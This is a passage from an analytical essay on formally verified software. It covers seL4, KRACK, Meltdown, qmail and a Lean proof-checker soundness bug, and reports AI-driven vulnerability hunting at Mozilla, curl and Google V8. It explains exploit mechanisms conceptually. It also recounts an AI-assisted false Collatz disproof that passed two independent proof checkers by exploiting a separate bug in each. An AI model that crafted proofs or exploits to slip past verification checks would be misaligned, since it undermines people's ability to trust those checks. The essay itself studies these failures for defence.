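| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes, since August 2026 | none reported |
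| 64-bit RISC-V | yes, except the fast message route | yes | yes |
| Real-time version, RISC-V | yes, since June 2026 | none reported | none reported |
| Real-time version, Arm | in progress | none reported | none reported |
| 64-bit Intel | yes, except the fast message route | no | no |
| One kernel shared by several processor cores | no | no | no |

Even these entries hold only for certain boards and settings. The 32-bit Intel version has no proofs, and neither do most of the RISC-V boards listed in seL4's *Supported platforms*. No configuration has a proof of the start-up code or the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach.

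The gap in the proof for multicore processors matters most in everyday use, because nearly all phones, laptops and servers have them. When two cores run kernel code at the same time, each can change data that the other is using, and a proof has to cover every order in which their steps might happen. Proofcraft is working on a design that avoids much of this difficulty by running a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

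### A counterexample of about 10,000 lines

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found verified code departing from its specification since the team finished the first proof in 2009. People have found defects in unverified configurations and in the start-up code over the same period. The project has an interest in reporting a clean record, but it published the kernel's source code in 2014, and a single counterexample from anyone else would disprove the claim.

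CompCert and seL4 therefore refute the claim that any complex program must contain flaws its makers cannot find, at least for the verified part of a program of about 10,000 lines with a clear specification. A program of that size can count as complex, because the C code of seL4 still had 144 defects after its makers had tested and used it, as the claim predicts for complex software, and the proof then found them.

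It's less clear whether the two cases refute the claim that flaws are practically certain at any price a maker could afford. Research agencies and governments paid for much of the seL4 work, and ordinary software companies have rarely paid for anything similar. At $362 per line, an operating system of ten million lines would cost $3.6 billion to write and verify, even if the cost per line did not rise with size. AI has since changed this calculation. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., November 2026) presented millions of lines of AI-written proof about the messaging software Signal.

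De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read such proofs. This mattered less than they expected, because a small program can check each step, and people who distrust that program can write another. Their point about specifications has held up better. The abstract specification of seL4 is more than half as long as the C code, and the project still runs tests to check whether the specified behaviour is what developers intended. Nobody has written a complete specification for a web browser or an office program, and its makers would probably disagree about what to put in it.

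HACMS suggests a way to get some of the benefit without specifying everything. The engineers proved nothing about the camera software and relied on the kernel to contain it. This works for requirements that separation can enforce, such as allowing only authorised commands to reach the flight computer. Separation can't ensure that the camera software reports what the camera sees, so an attacker who controlled that software could still send false data to the rest of the helicopter.

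## How verified systems have still failed, 2005–2026

Besides the theorem about seL4, the helicopter's engineers relied on the code around the kernel to work, the processor to behave as expected, the specification to cover what mattered, and the program that checked the proof to be right. Any of these can fail while the theorem stays true. Researchers have since found failures of each kind in systems that people had proved correct or built with unusual care.

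### Unverified code at the edge

A verified program still has to receive requests, send replies and write to disk, and its developers often leave that work to unverified code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules that keeps the copies consistent. These protocols are very hard to implement correctly, and the developers of all three programs had proved that their code implemented them correctly.

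Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Eleven affected the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools.

One of the bugs in Verdi let a client send extra commands inside a single request. Clients sent commands as text, with spaces between the parts of each command and a new line at the end. The name of a stored item could also contain spaces and new lines, and the code that sent the request passed them on unchanged. Fonseca and colleagues asked for an item whose name contained a new line followed by the text of a second request. The server treated this as two requests and answered both. The client expected one answer, so it took the second as the reply to its next request. Every later answer was then one behind, so when the client asked for the third item, it received the value of the second.

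Verdi's theorem was still true, because it covered only what the servers do with the commands that reach them.

Another bug caused a crash in a function that came from the verified code itself. The function built a list by calling itself once for each entry, and each call used some memory. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server helping it catch up ran out of memory for these calls and crashed. Verdi's developers had set out to prove that clients never receive inconsistent answers, not that the servers keep running, and their proof did not account for memory limits.

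IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request only once, although the program did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification, even though a repeated message could now add to a counter twice. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this property.

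Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, but found none. By contrast, the known bugs in mature distributed systems without proofs include many protocol errors. In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the proper comparison is with systems checked by other techniques with the same effort. The objection is fair, because the study is good evidence that the proofs worked but doesn't show that they eliminated protocol errors with the least effort.

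### A key installed twice

Most protected Wi-Fi networks in 2017 used a standard called WPA2. When a device joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, the network's radio base station. This "four-way handshake" gives both sides a new encryption key. In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack on the handshake that let someone within radio range read encrypted traffic. The cryptographer Matthew Green asked in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) how the attack was possible when He, Sundararajan and colleagues had proved the handshake secure in 2005.

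The attack exploits the way WPA2 encrypts data. The device generates a string of bits *k* from the key and a packet number, then combines it with the message *m* to get the encrypted packet *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ flips each bit of *m* wherever *k* has a 1. Every packet needs a new number, because two packets with the same key and number share the same *k*. An attacker who knows or guesses one of the two messages can then compute *k* = *c* ⊕ *m* and read the other.

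1. The access point sends message 3. The device installs the key, sets its packet number to zero, replies with message 4 and starts sending encrypted data.
2. The attacker blocks message 4.
3. The access point assumes that message 3 got lost and sends it again.
4. The device installs the same key a second time, which sets the packet number back to zero.
5. The next packets use the same strings of bits as the first ones.

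Devices running Android 6 were more vulnerable because their software erased the key from memory after installing it, as a remark in the standard suggested. When the software installed the key a second time, it therefore installed a key of all zeros.

The 2005 proof showed that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages or replays them. That remained true, since KRACK never reveals the key. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure provided that packet numbers never repeat under one key. But the model of the handshake left out key installation, so nobody had proved that the handshake met this condition. Vanhoef noticed the problem while checking a claim about OpenBSD's code for another paper, and wondered what would happen if the program called its key-installation function twice.

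Green thought that nobody had analysed the two parts together because doing so is "just plain hard". A reader replied that it is not, and that the people who wrote the standard would have found the flaw if they had had to supply a proof. In 2020 *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK, and a proof that the repaired protocol protects its keys. The work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding a standard of more than 3,000 pages. Although considerable for a research group, that effort is very small for an industry whose standard protects most of the world's wireless traffic.

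### Processors that leak through timing

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two flaws in processors, Meltdown and Spectre. Both exploit the fact that a fast processor runs ahead of itself, carrying out instructions before it knows whether it should. If it turns out that it shouldn't have, it discards the results, but not every trace of them. Meltdown works roughly like this:

1. The attacker's program asks for a byte of the operating system's memory, which it has no right to read.
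2. Before the processor has finished checking that right, it goes on to the next instructions. These use the secret byte, which has 256 possible values, to select one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory, and read from it.
3. The check fails, and the processor discards everything it has read. But a copy of the selected place stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
4. The program times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. One is much faster than the rest, and its position gives the value of the byte.

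Spectre makes the processor execute instructions speculatively inside another program, which then leaks its own data in a similar way. For example, a script on a web page could read the memory of the browser that runs it.

seL4 had no special protection against these attacks. Its developers added some in version 9.0.0, which seL4 (2018) announced in April. Against Meltdown, they left only a small window of the kernel in the memory map that a processor uses while an ordinary program runs, so that an attacker has little to read. Owners of processors without the flaw can switch this off.

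Meltdown and Spectre did not falsify any of seL4's theorems. Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors, and the seL4 versions for those processors had no confidentiality proof. The proof for Arm processors excluded timing. That is little comfort to a customer who wants a key to stay secret, because a leak through timing exposes the key just as a leak through memory does.

The seL4 developers are trying to close the gap with "time protection", which is meant to stop one program from affecting how fast another runs. *Time Protection* (2018) describes a first version, which they built into seL4 and tested on Arm and Intel-type processors. Heiser (2018) listed the shared parts of a processor through which programs can affect each other's speed, including caches and the predictors that guess which instruction comes next. An operating system can divide some of these parts between programs and reset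 others whenever it switches programs. A reset can take longer if the previous program was busy, so the system must also wait until a fixed time before starting the next program.

The operating system can do this only on a processor that supports it. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, reported in October 2018 that current processors lacked the necessary mechanisms. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that a proof could rule out such leaks on hardware that honours a suitable contract. The proof would have to show only that timing does not depend on what other programs do, without predicting how long anything takes. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formally models the hardware mechanisms, which software developers can't supply themselves, and connects the model to seL4's existing confidentiality proofs.

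### The memory limit in qmail

D. J. Bernstein wrote the mail server qmail with more care than most programmers take, though nobody had formally verified it. He started it in 1995 out of frustration with Sendmail, a popular mail server in which people found 14 security holes in 1996 and 1997. In March 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. *The qmail security guarantee* lists the rules he followed. He split qmail into small programs that do not trust each other, and let only two of them run with full privileges. He also wrote his own routines for handling text, which he said made it "very easy to avoid buffer overruns".

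In May 2005 Georgi Guninski reported that those routines had three flaws, which appeared on computers with several gigabytes of memory. qmail assumed that the length of any piece of text fits comfortably into a 32-bit number, which can count to about four billion. Bernstein denied that the flaws mattered, answering that "nobody gives gigabytes of memory" to each copy of qmail-smtpd, the program that receives mail from the network.

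Fifteen years later, the security company Qualys audited qmail and found the same flaws. Its *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) confirms that Bernstein was right about qmail-smtpd. In every qmail package Qualys examined, the start-up script limited that program's memory, to about 7 megabytes on the Linux distribution Debian 10. But qmail-local, which delivers messages to users' mailboxes, used the same routines, and none of the packages limited its memory.

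To exploit this, Qualys sent a message with a header line nearly 4 gigabytes long. When a line outgrows its buffer, qmail allocates a new one with room for the line plus one eighth. For this line that came to about 4.5 gigabytes, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so the size wrapped around to about half a gigabyte. qmail then copied nearly 4 gigabytes into the half-gigabyte buffer and overwrote the memory beyond it. Qualys turned this into a reliable way to run any command on the server as any user except root, the administrator. Bernstein had designed qmail-local never to run as root, which limited the damage even though his assumption had failed.

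Bernstein responded that he ran every qmail program with a memory limit of about 12 megabytes and recommended that others do the same. According to Qualys, he attributed the flaw to the start-up scripts and paid no reward. Solar Designer (2020), in *Short notes on qmail security guarantee*, searched the qmail package and found no mention that safe use requires a memory limit. The qmail home page advertised "No random limits". Zalewski (2020) argued in the same discussion that developers may rely on unusual constraints only if the program checks when it runs that they hold. Qualys wrote a check of this kind, a few lines long, that refuses any request for 256 megabytes or more.

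An attempted proof might have exposed the missing check sooner. If Bernstein had then assumed an upper limit on length instead of adding the check, the assumption would have applied to every program that uses the routine, including qmail-local. Somebody would still have had to make sure each start-up script met that assumption.

Bernstein's care also did not extend to later changes to qmail. *CVE-2026-41113* (Coopersmith, April 2026) relays a report about a version of qmail that another developer maintains. An attacker who controlled an internet domain's records could hide a command in the name of a mail server, and that version would run it.

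### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Lean is a proof assistant, like the Coq and Isabelle/HOL systems behind CompCert and seL4. A small part of it, the checker, examines every finished proof, so that nobody has to trust the people or programs that wrote it. (Lean's developers call this part the kernel, but it is unrelated to operating-system kernels.) On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's official checker accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

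*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains why the disproof was worthless. The official checker failed to examine some parameters in definitions of a certain complicated kind of data type. A nonsensical expression in one of those parameters led to a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. nanoda examined those parameters but had an unrelated bug: it did not check the name of a type in another kind of expression. The disproof got past both checkers by putting an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted where the official checker did not look.

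The case shows that independent checkers give limited protection. Two checkers with unrelated bugs will rarely both accept an accidentally faulty proof, but someone searching for a faulty proof that both accept can exploit a bug in each. Kumar thought it a coincidence that the disproof appeared so soon after nanoda's repair, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

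Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported the official checker's bug on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Only definitions handed directly to the checker could trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that normally processes users' text would have rejected them. Some people suggested restricting direct access to the checker. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, replied that an attacker could bypass any restriction by writing the stored files directly, and that the checker has to reject bad definitions by itself. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the official checker. It found several, all of which nanoda caught.

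By October Lean came with four additional checkers, and a single command runs a proof through all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, the first checker written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent, meaning it never accepts a contradiction. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche can check Mathlib, a 2.5-million-line mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

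The proof rests on assumptions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this power can prove its own consistency, so con-leche's proof assumes that a form of set theory is consistent. The official checker, which had just turned out to have bugs, checked the proof, although anyone can recheck it with the other checkers. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program may also have bugs. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. To pass both programs, a false proof would have to exploit flaws in both compilers or in the assumptions the programs share.

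### seL4's assumptions and its security record

The seL4 project publishes a list of what could still go wrong. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs take the following for granted:

- About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code on Arm processors are correct, and about as many on others.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
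- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and doing so does not otherwise affect its behaviour.
- The team has found all the conditions under which the kernel's own view of memory stays stable. The prover does not force this part to be complete, so readers have to trust the team's judgement.
- Devices that can write to memory directly, such as some network cards, are absent or do not misbehave.
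- For confidentiality only, the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The project acknowledges that this is false, because of timing.

The proofs also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and the prover is correct, but the project team considers these assumptions much less likely to cause trouble.

Since 2024, the seL4 project's release notes have reported at least four flaws that could crash the whole kernel. seL4 (2024) described two, seL4 (2025) a third and seL4 (2026) a fourth.

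| Fixed | What a program could do to crash the kernel | Where the flaw lay |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Send an interrupt to a virtual processor that belonged to no thread | Multicore Arm with virtualisation, which has no proof |
| July 2024 | Request a cache operation on a page that it could not write to | Cache management on 64-bit Arm |
| November 2025 | Create or delete virtual processors in certain ways | Intel-type processors with virtualisation, which have no proof |
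| July 2026 | Request a cache operation on a page that was no longer in use | Cache management on 32-bit Arm |

Gerwin Klein confirmed on the project's mailing list that the first cache flaw was in every release from 5.0.0 until the fix. The third flaw went back to version 4.0.0. The project rated it as critical, but pointed out that only programs with the right to create such objects could exploit it, and that many systems give this right only to trusted components.

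In none of the four cases did verified code break its specification while the assumptions held. The July 2026 flaw comes closest, because the kernel itself failed to check whether the page was still in use, and 32-bit Arm has the fullest set of proofs. The proofs assume that cache operations don't affect the kernel's behaviour, but on a real processor this cache operation could cause a fault. One could fairly object that this assumption covers too many of the kernel's own mistakes. According to the project's list, the assumption holds if the kernel uses these operations "correctly", which it did not. If makers can count any mistake of this sort as a failed assumption, their record will always look clean. The project responds that the proofs state these assumptions in formal logic, so outsiders can check whether a given flaw violates one.

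### Have the flaws only moved?

Proof seems to remove flaws rather than only move them elsewhere, although an attacker who can't break the kernel will try the network code, the processor or the start-up scripts, and needs only one of them to fail. Verdi's proof did not cause the bugs in its network code, which its developers would have had to write anyway. If proofs only moved flaws, Fonseca and colleagues should have found about as many bugs in total as in comparable systems without proofs, but they found none in the hardest part of any of the three systems. The same developers produced verified and unverified versions of seL4, and the known flaws are in the unverified versions or in parts that the proofs assume are correct. This comparison is a little unfair to the unverified versions, because features such as multicore support are harder to program as well as harder to verify.

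On a more favourable reading, a proof leaves reviewers a shorter, written list of places to look for faults. This seems right for seL4's own code. On Arm, reviewers have about 1,500 lines of assembly and start-up code to examine by hand, instead of more than 10,000. But the list also includes the assumption that the hardware works. That one assumption covers a processor that is far more complicated than the kernel and whose design outsiders usually can't inspect.

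A list of assumptions can also be incomplete. The 2005 handshake proof did not cover the possibility that a device might install the key twice, because its model had no such step. But the condition that packet numbers must not repeat was on record for years before KRACK, as was qmail's assumption about the length of text. Those flaws survived because nobody was responsible for checking the conditions against the finished systems and rechecking them when computers had more memory.

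Some of that checking can be automatic. The seL4 release of July 2026 focused on validating assumptions and adding checks to unverified code. While extending the proofs to new versions, the developers found several of the problems that the release fixed. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the specifications, the tools and the code next to the verified parts. The tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers had already found those bugs when they designed the tests.

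## AI search for flaws in deployed software, 2026

Nobody has written a complete specification for a web browser, so browser makers mostly search for flaws instead of trying to prove that there are none. In 2026 AI made this search far more productive. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed more security flaws in April 2026 than in all of 2025, and predicted that software makers would be able to find all such flaws. If this prediction is right, a large program could become a counterexample to the claim that complex systems are inevitably broken after release, even without a proof that the program has no flaws.

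### 271 flaws in one release

Early in 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for security flaws, and Mozilla fixed 22 in Firefox 148 as a result. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Mozilla remarked that a single flaw of this kind would have been a red alert in 2025.

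Two weeks later, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reported that Firefox's developers had fixed 423 security flaws in the whole of April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026.

| How people found the flaws fixed in April | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
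| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods at Mozilla | about 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

Mozilla said only that the three middle groups were roughly equal and totaled 111. AI therefore found about four fifths of the flaws, and outsiders reported a tenth, some probably with AI's help.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that something as ordinary as visiting a web page could trigger the flaw, but not necessarily that an attacker could use it to take over the browser. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take control of that process and another to get out of it. Mozilla seldom checks whether a flaw would be useful to an attacker. It assumes that any serious memory error might be, and uses the time saved to find and fix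 more of them.

### Propose, test, run

Mozilla had experimented with AI for a few years before this, using older models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for flaws in risky parts of the code. Too many of the reported flaws were false, and an engineer can spend hours checking a false report that takes a moment to generate.

The new method gives the model a harness, which is software that lets it run programs and see what happens. Mozilla built its own on top of the machinery it already used for fuzzing. The search goes roughly like this:

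1. Mozilla's staff, helped by automatic signals, choose a file that looks worth searching. The harness starts a temporary virtual machine and tells the model that there is a bug in this part of the code, and to find it.
2. The model reads the code and proposes a way in which it could go wrong.
3. The model writes a test case, such as a web page, that should make this happen.
4. The harness runs the test case. If nothing goes wrong, the model can revise its idea or drop it.
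5. If the test succeeds, the flaw goes into Mozilla's ordinary process. Mozilla checks whether it is already known, and engineers judge how serious it is, write a fix and release it.

Running the test removes most of the false alarms, because a crash that an engineer can reproduce is hard to dispute. The method probably suits memory errors best, because a memory checker like the one Böck used to rediscover Heartbleed can recognise them automatically. Tests are harder to automate when the flaw is that the browser does something its users wouldn't expect.

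One of the flaws was in the code that lays out tables. A cell in a web page's table can span several rows, and a span of zero has a special meaning. Firefox limits the span to fit in a 16-bit number, whose maximum is 65,535. The model wrote a very short page that set the span to zero and then added more than 65,535 rows, which bypassed the limit and overflowed the number. Fuzzers had missed this for years, presumably because they rarely combine a span of zero with so many rows. Other flaws had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years. To demonstrate one of them, the model imitated a malicious DNS server, which gives browsers the network addresses of websites.

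When the model looked for ways out of the sandbox, Mozilla let it change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code ran only inside the sandbox. This simulates an attacker who has already taken over the sandboxed process, much as DARPA's red team began its attack on the helicopter from inside the camera partition. Fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding ways out of a sandbox.

### Attacks that earlier work had blocked

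The harness's logs also show that the model tried many times to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, and that an earlier change to Firefox stopped it. In JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, a prototype is a shared object from which many others inherit their behaviour, so anyone who can change it changes all of those objects at once. In recent years several researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes in the browser's privileged part. Mozilla then froze these prototypes by default, so that nothing could change them, instead of repairing each case.

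This is stronger evidence than an ordinary absence of reports, because Mozilla knows that a capable searcher tried to find flaws. Like the lack of buffer overflows in Multics, it suggests that designers can prevent a whole class of flaws at once. But Mozilla can't prevent every class this way. It has moved parts of Firefox to Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older C++ code.

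### "The defects are finite"

Mozilla concluded from this that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would finally be able to find them all. One reason was that its engineers knew of no category of flaw that human experts can find and Mythos can't. Another was that they had seen no flaw from Mythos that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which they took as a sign that better models will not uncover entirely new kinds. Attackers have long profited from flaws that take an expert months to find, because software makers could not afford to search everything that carefully. Mozilla argued that this advantage shrinks if a machine can find the same flaws cheaply.

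The first half of the conclusion is true of any fixed program, since a finite text can contain only finitely many mistakes. The second half is much harder to establish, because a model that can find flaws of every known kind may still miss many individual flaws of each kind. The absence of new kinds so far is also weak evidence about better models, which might find subtler combinations of familiar mistakes. Two weeks later Mozilla was more cautious, writing that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws but was pleased with the direction.

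Firefox is also not a fixed program. Suppose its developers add *r* flaws a month, and each month's search finds a share *f* of all the flaws then present. The number left after each search settles at

*r*(1 − *f*)/*f*

If developers add 50 flaws a month and a monthly search finds half of those present, the number left after each search settles at 50. If the search finds 90%, the number settles at about six. It reaches zero only if the search misses nothing or developers stop adding flaws.

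Mozilla's optimism depends on how people use AI to write software as well as on how they use it to search for flaws. In a footnote, Mozilla warns that as AI takes a larger part in development, code may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws may then become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. It therefore calls human comprehensibility an essential property to maintain. In the formula, if AI lets developers write ten times as much code, with flaws in proportion, the six remaining flaws would rise to 56. Code that is harder to understand would also lower *f*, at least for human reviewers.

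### Firefox after May

Outsiders found no fewer flaws in Firefox after the spring, which suggests that many remain. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 154* (2026), published on 18 August, lists 54 flaws individually and credits nearly 50 of them to people outside Mozilla, more than the 41 outside reports behind all of April's fixes. One researcher at OpenAI reported five of them. Four more entries group flaws that Mozilla found itself, and one of those groups affected a version of Firefox from 2023 that still receives security fixes.

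Later releases are harder to compare with earlier ones because Mozilla changed how it counts flaws. It used to group many memory errors it had found itself under one entry in the public CVE catalogue. Each now gets its own entry, according to Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). The totals for Firefox 158 to 161 come from eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026), the Japanese reports Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) and 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026), and the Russian OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026).

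| Version | Released in 2026 | Security flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 158 | 13 October | 77 |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 167 |
| Firefox 160 | 10 November | 99 |
| Firefox 161 | 24 November | 110 |

These add up to 244 flaws in October and 209 in November. April's 423 also counted individual flaws, so the comparison is reasonable. Mozilla was fixing about half as many as in April, but still eight to ten times as many as in a typical month of 2025.

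The fall since April might mean that the easy flaws are running out, or only that April's figure included a backlog. We can't tell which without knowing how hard people searched, what models they used and how much new code Mozilla had added. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because makers don't have to list the flaws they find themselves. The figures do show that Firefox still had flaws after seven months of intensive searching, and that outsiders were still finding some of them after release.

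Arghire (2026), in *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*, reports that version 156 of Google's Chrome browser, released in October, fixed 163 memory corruption errors and 125 cases in which the program used memory after freeing it. A week later, an update to the same version fixed another 52 flaws, four of them critical, according to Arghire (2026) in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*.

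### curl, Linux and the yearly total

The best evidence that flaws do become scarce comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over networks. It has about 176,000 lines of C, and more than 20 billion copies run in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes what happened when somebody with access to Mythos searched the code in May.

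Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, and one was an ordinary bug. Mythos also found about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and nearly all of them were real. It found no memory errors and attributed this to curl's precautions, such as upper limits on buffer sizes and on every number the program reads.

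In the eight to ten months before Mythos searched curl, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, perhaps a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought it natural that the earlier tools had found more, since there were more bugs left and they were easier to find. This fits Ozment and Schechter's picture of OpenBSD, in which each discovery makes the next one a little harder. Stenberg also concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. That seems fair for curl, but one search of a small, heavily tested program is limited evidence of how well the model does elsewhere. Mozilla had searched a much larger program repeatedly, with a harness that its engineers kept adjusting.

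But curl's developers also still had work to do, because security researchers had begun using AI well and were sending them many good reports. More arrived while Stenberg was drafting the article. A search that finds almost nothing may therefore mean only that the searcher has found nearly everything their method can find.

A team at Arizona State University first counted about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and then about 1,000 after improving its methods. The kernel had not become three times as flawed between the counts, so the first count had missed most of the flaws. Nothing in the second count shows that it is complete.

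The number of software vulnerabilities published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November. The total includes old and new programs, and serious and trivial flaws. It also depends on how flaws are counted. Mozilla, for example, lists its memory errors separately, which can add dozens of entries with a single release. The total therefore doesn't show how many flaws remain in any one program, but it makes it hard to believe that software in general was close to running out of them.

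### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The same method, called capture–recapture, works for flaws if two searchers look independently. If one finds *n*₁ flaws, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* are the same, then

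total ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

Google has suitable data for V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, where two automatic systems examine new code. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs to find errors in the compilers inside JavaScript engines (Groß, Koch and colleagues, *FUZZILLI*, 2023). Big Sleep is an AI agent from Google's security team Project Zero and its AI laboratory DeepMind. SecurityWeek reported in *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* that one of Big Sleep's first successes was a flaw in the database program SQLite that Google's researchers could not find again by ordinary fuzzing. Fuzzilli usually starts testing new V8 code within hours, while Big Sleep reviews changes once a day and writes a test case for each suspected flaw.

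*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the results of Big Sleep and Fuzzilli from April to September 2026. Which tool found more depends on what one counts. Big Sleep filed more reports (441 to 316), but Fuzzilli filed more that were labelled "vulnerability" (178 to 95). Many were duplicates or needed no repair. If we count only reports that led to a fix, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli 37.

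Groß puts the overlap in the specific bugs at 25%. For capture–recapture it matters what this is a share of, and the phrase allows several readings:

| If the 25% is a share of | Flaws both found | Estimated total | Flaws neither found |
|---|---|---|---|
| all the different flaws | 16 | 102 | 36 |
| Big Sleep's 45 | 11 | 148 | 77 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 9 | 180 | 107 |

The 25% overlap is probably too low, because this way of comparing the tools tends to underestimate it, as Groß notes. Two likely reasons are that engineers often fix a flaw before the second tool can find it, and that reports marked as duplicates drop out of the count. Groß therefore also used vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to test how far the two tools *could* find the same flaws, and got an overlap of about 60%. If 60% of the distinct flaws in the six-month sample were common to both tools, the estimated total would be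 only 54, and three would remain undiscovered.

The same 82 discoveries are therefore compatible with anywhere from three to more than a hundred missed flaws. The estimate also excludes flaws that have been in V8 for years, because it covers only code new enough for both tools to have examined.

### Shared blind spots

A second error pushes the estimate the other way. The formula assumes that the second searcher is no more likely to find a flaw the first one found than any other flaw, but some flaws are easier than others for every searcher to find.

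Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are easy to find and 900 are hard. Two tools each find half of the easy flaws and 1% of the hard ones, or about 59 flaws (50 easy and 9 hard). About 25 flaws appear in both sets, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 59 × 59 ÷ 25, or about 139 flaws, instead of 1,000. The estimate is too low because both tools find mostly flaws from the same small group, which increases the overlap, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's result.

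More generally, let the tools' average chances of finding a flaw be *a* and *b*, and let *c* be the covariance between their chances, which is positive if flaws that are easy for one tool tend to be easy for the other. Out of *N* flaws, the tools can expect to share *N*(*ab* + *c*), so the formula gives roughly

*N* × *ab*/(*ab* + *c*)

This is less than *N* whenever *c* is positive. If each tool is strong where the other is weak, *c* is negative and the estimate is too high.

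An AI agent and a fuzzer make a better pair than two similar AI agents because they search in such different ways. Groß found that many flaws were within reach of only one of them, whichever figure for the overlap is right, and recommends that makers use both. However, both can find a flaw only by producing a test case that makes V8 misbehave visibly. Only a proof could rule out flaws that never show up this way, and agreement between the two is no evidence of how many there are.

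So capture–recapture can provide better evidence that many flaws remain than that few do. If two good searchers rarely find the same flaws, many probably remain, provided the overlap has been counted properly. If they nearly always find the same flaws, there may be few left, or the searchers may be too similar.

### Who gains from cheaper search

Makers have a clear advantage in seeing new code first. Fuzzilli and Big Sleep examine changes to V8 before most users receive them. AI tools review proposed changes to curl alongside human reviewers, and Mozilla plans to search each change to Firefox as it comes in. A flaw that a maker catches at this stage cannot be discovered after release. By the attacker–defender formula, the overall benefit of cheaper search to defenders depends on how many flaws there are and how quickly makers fix them.

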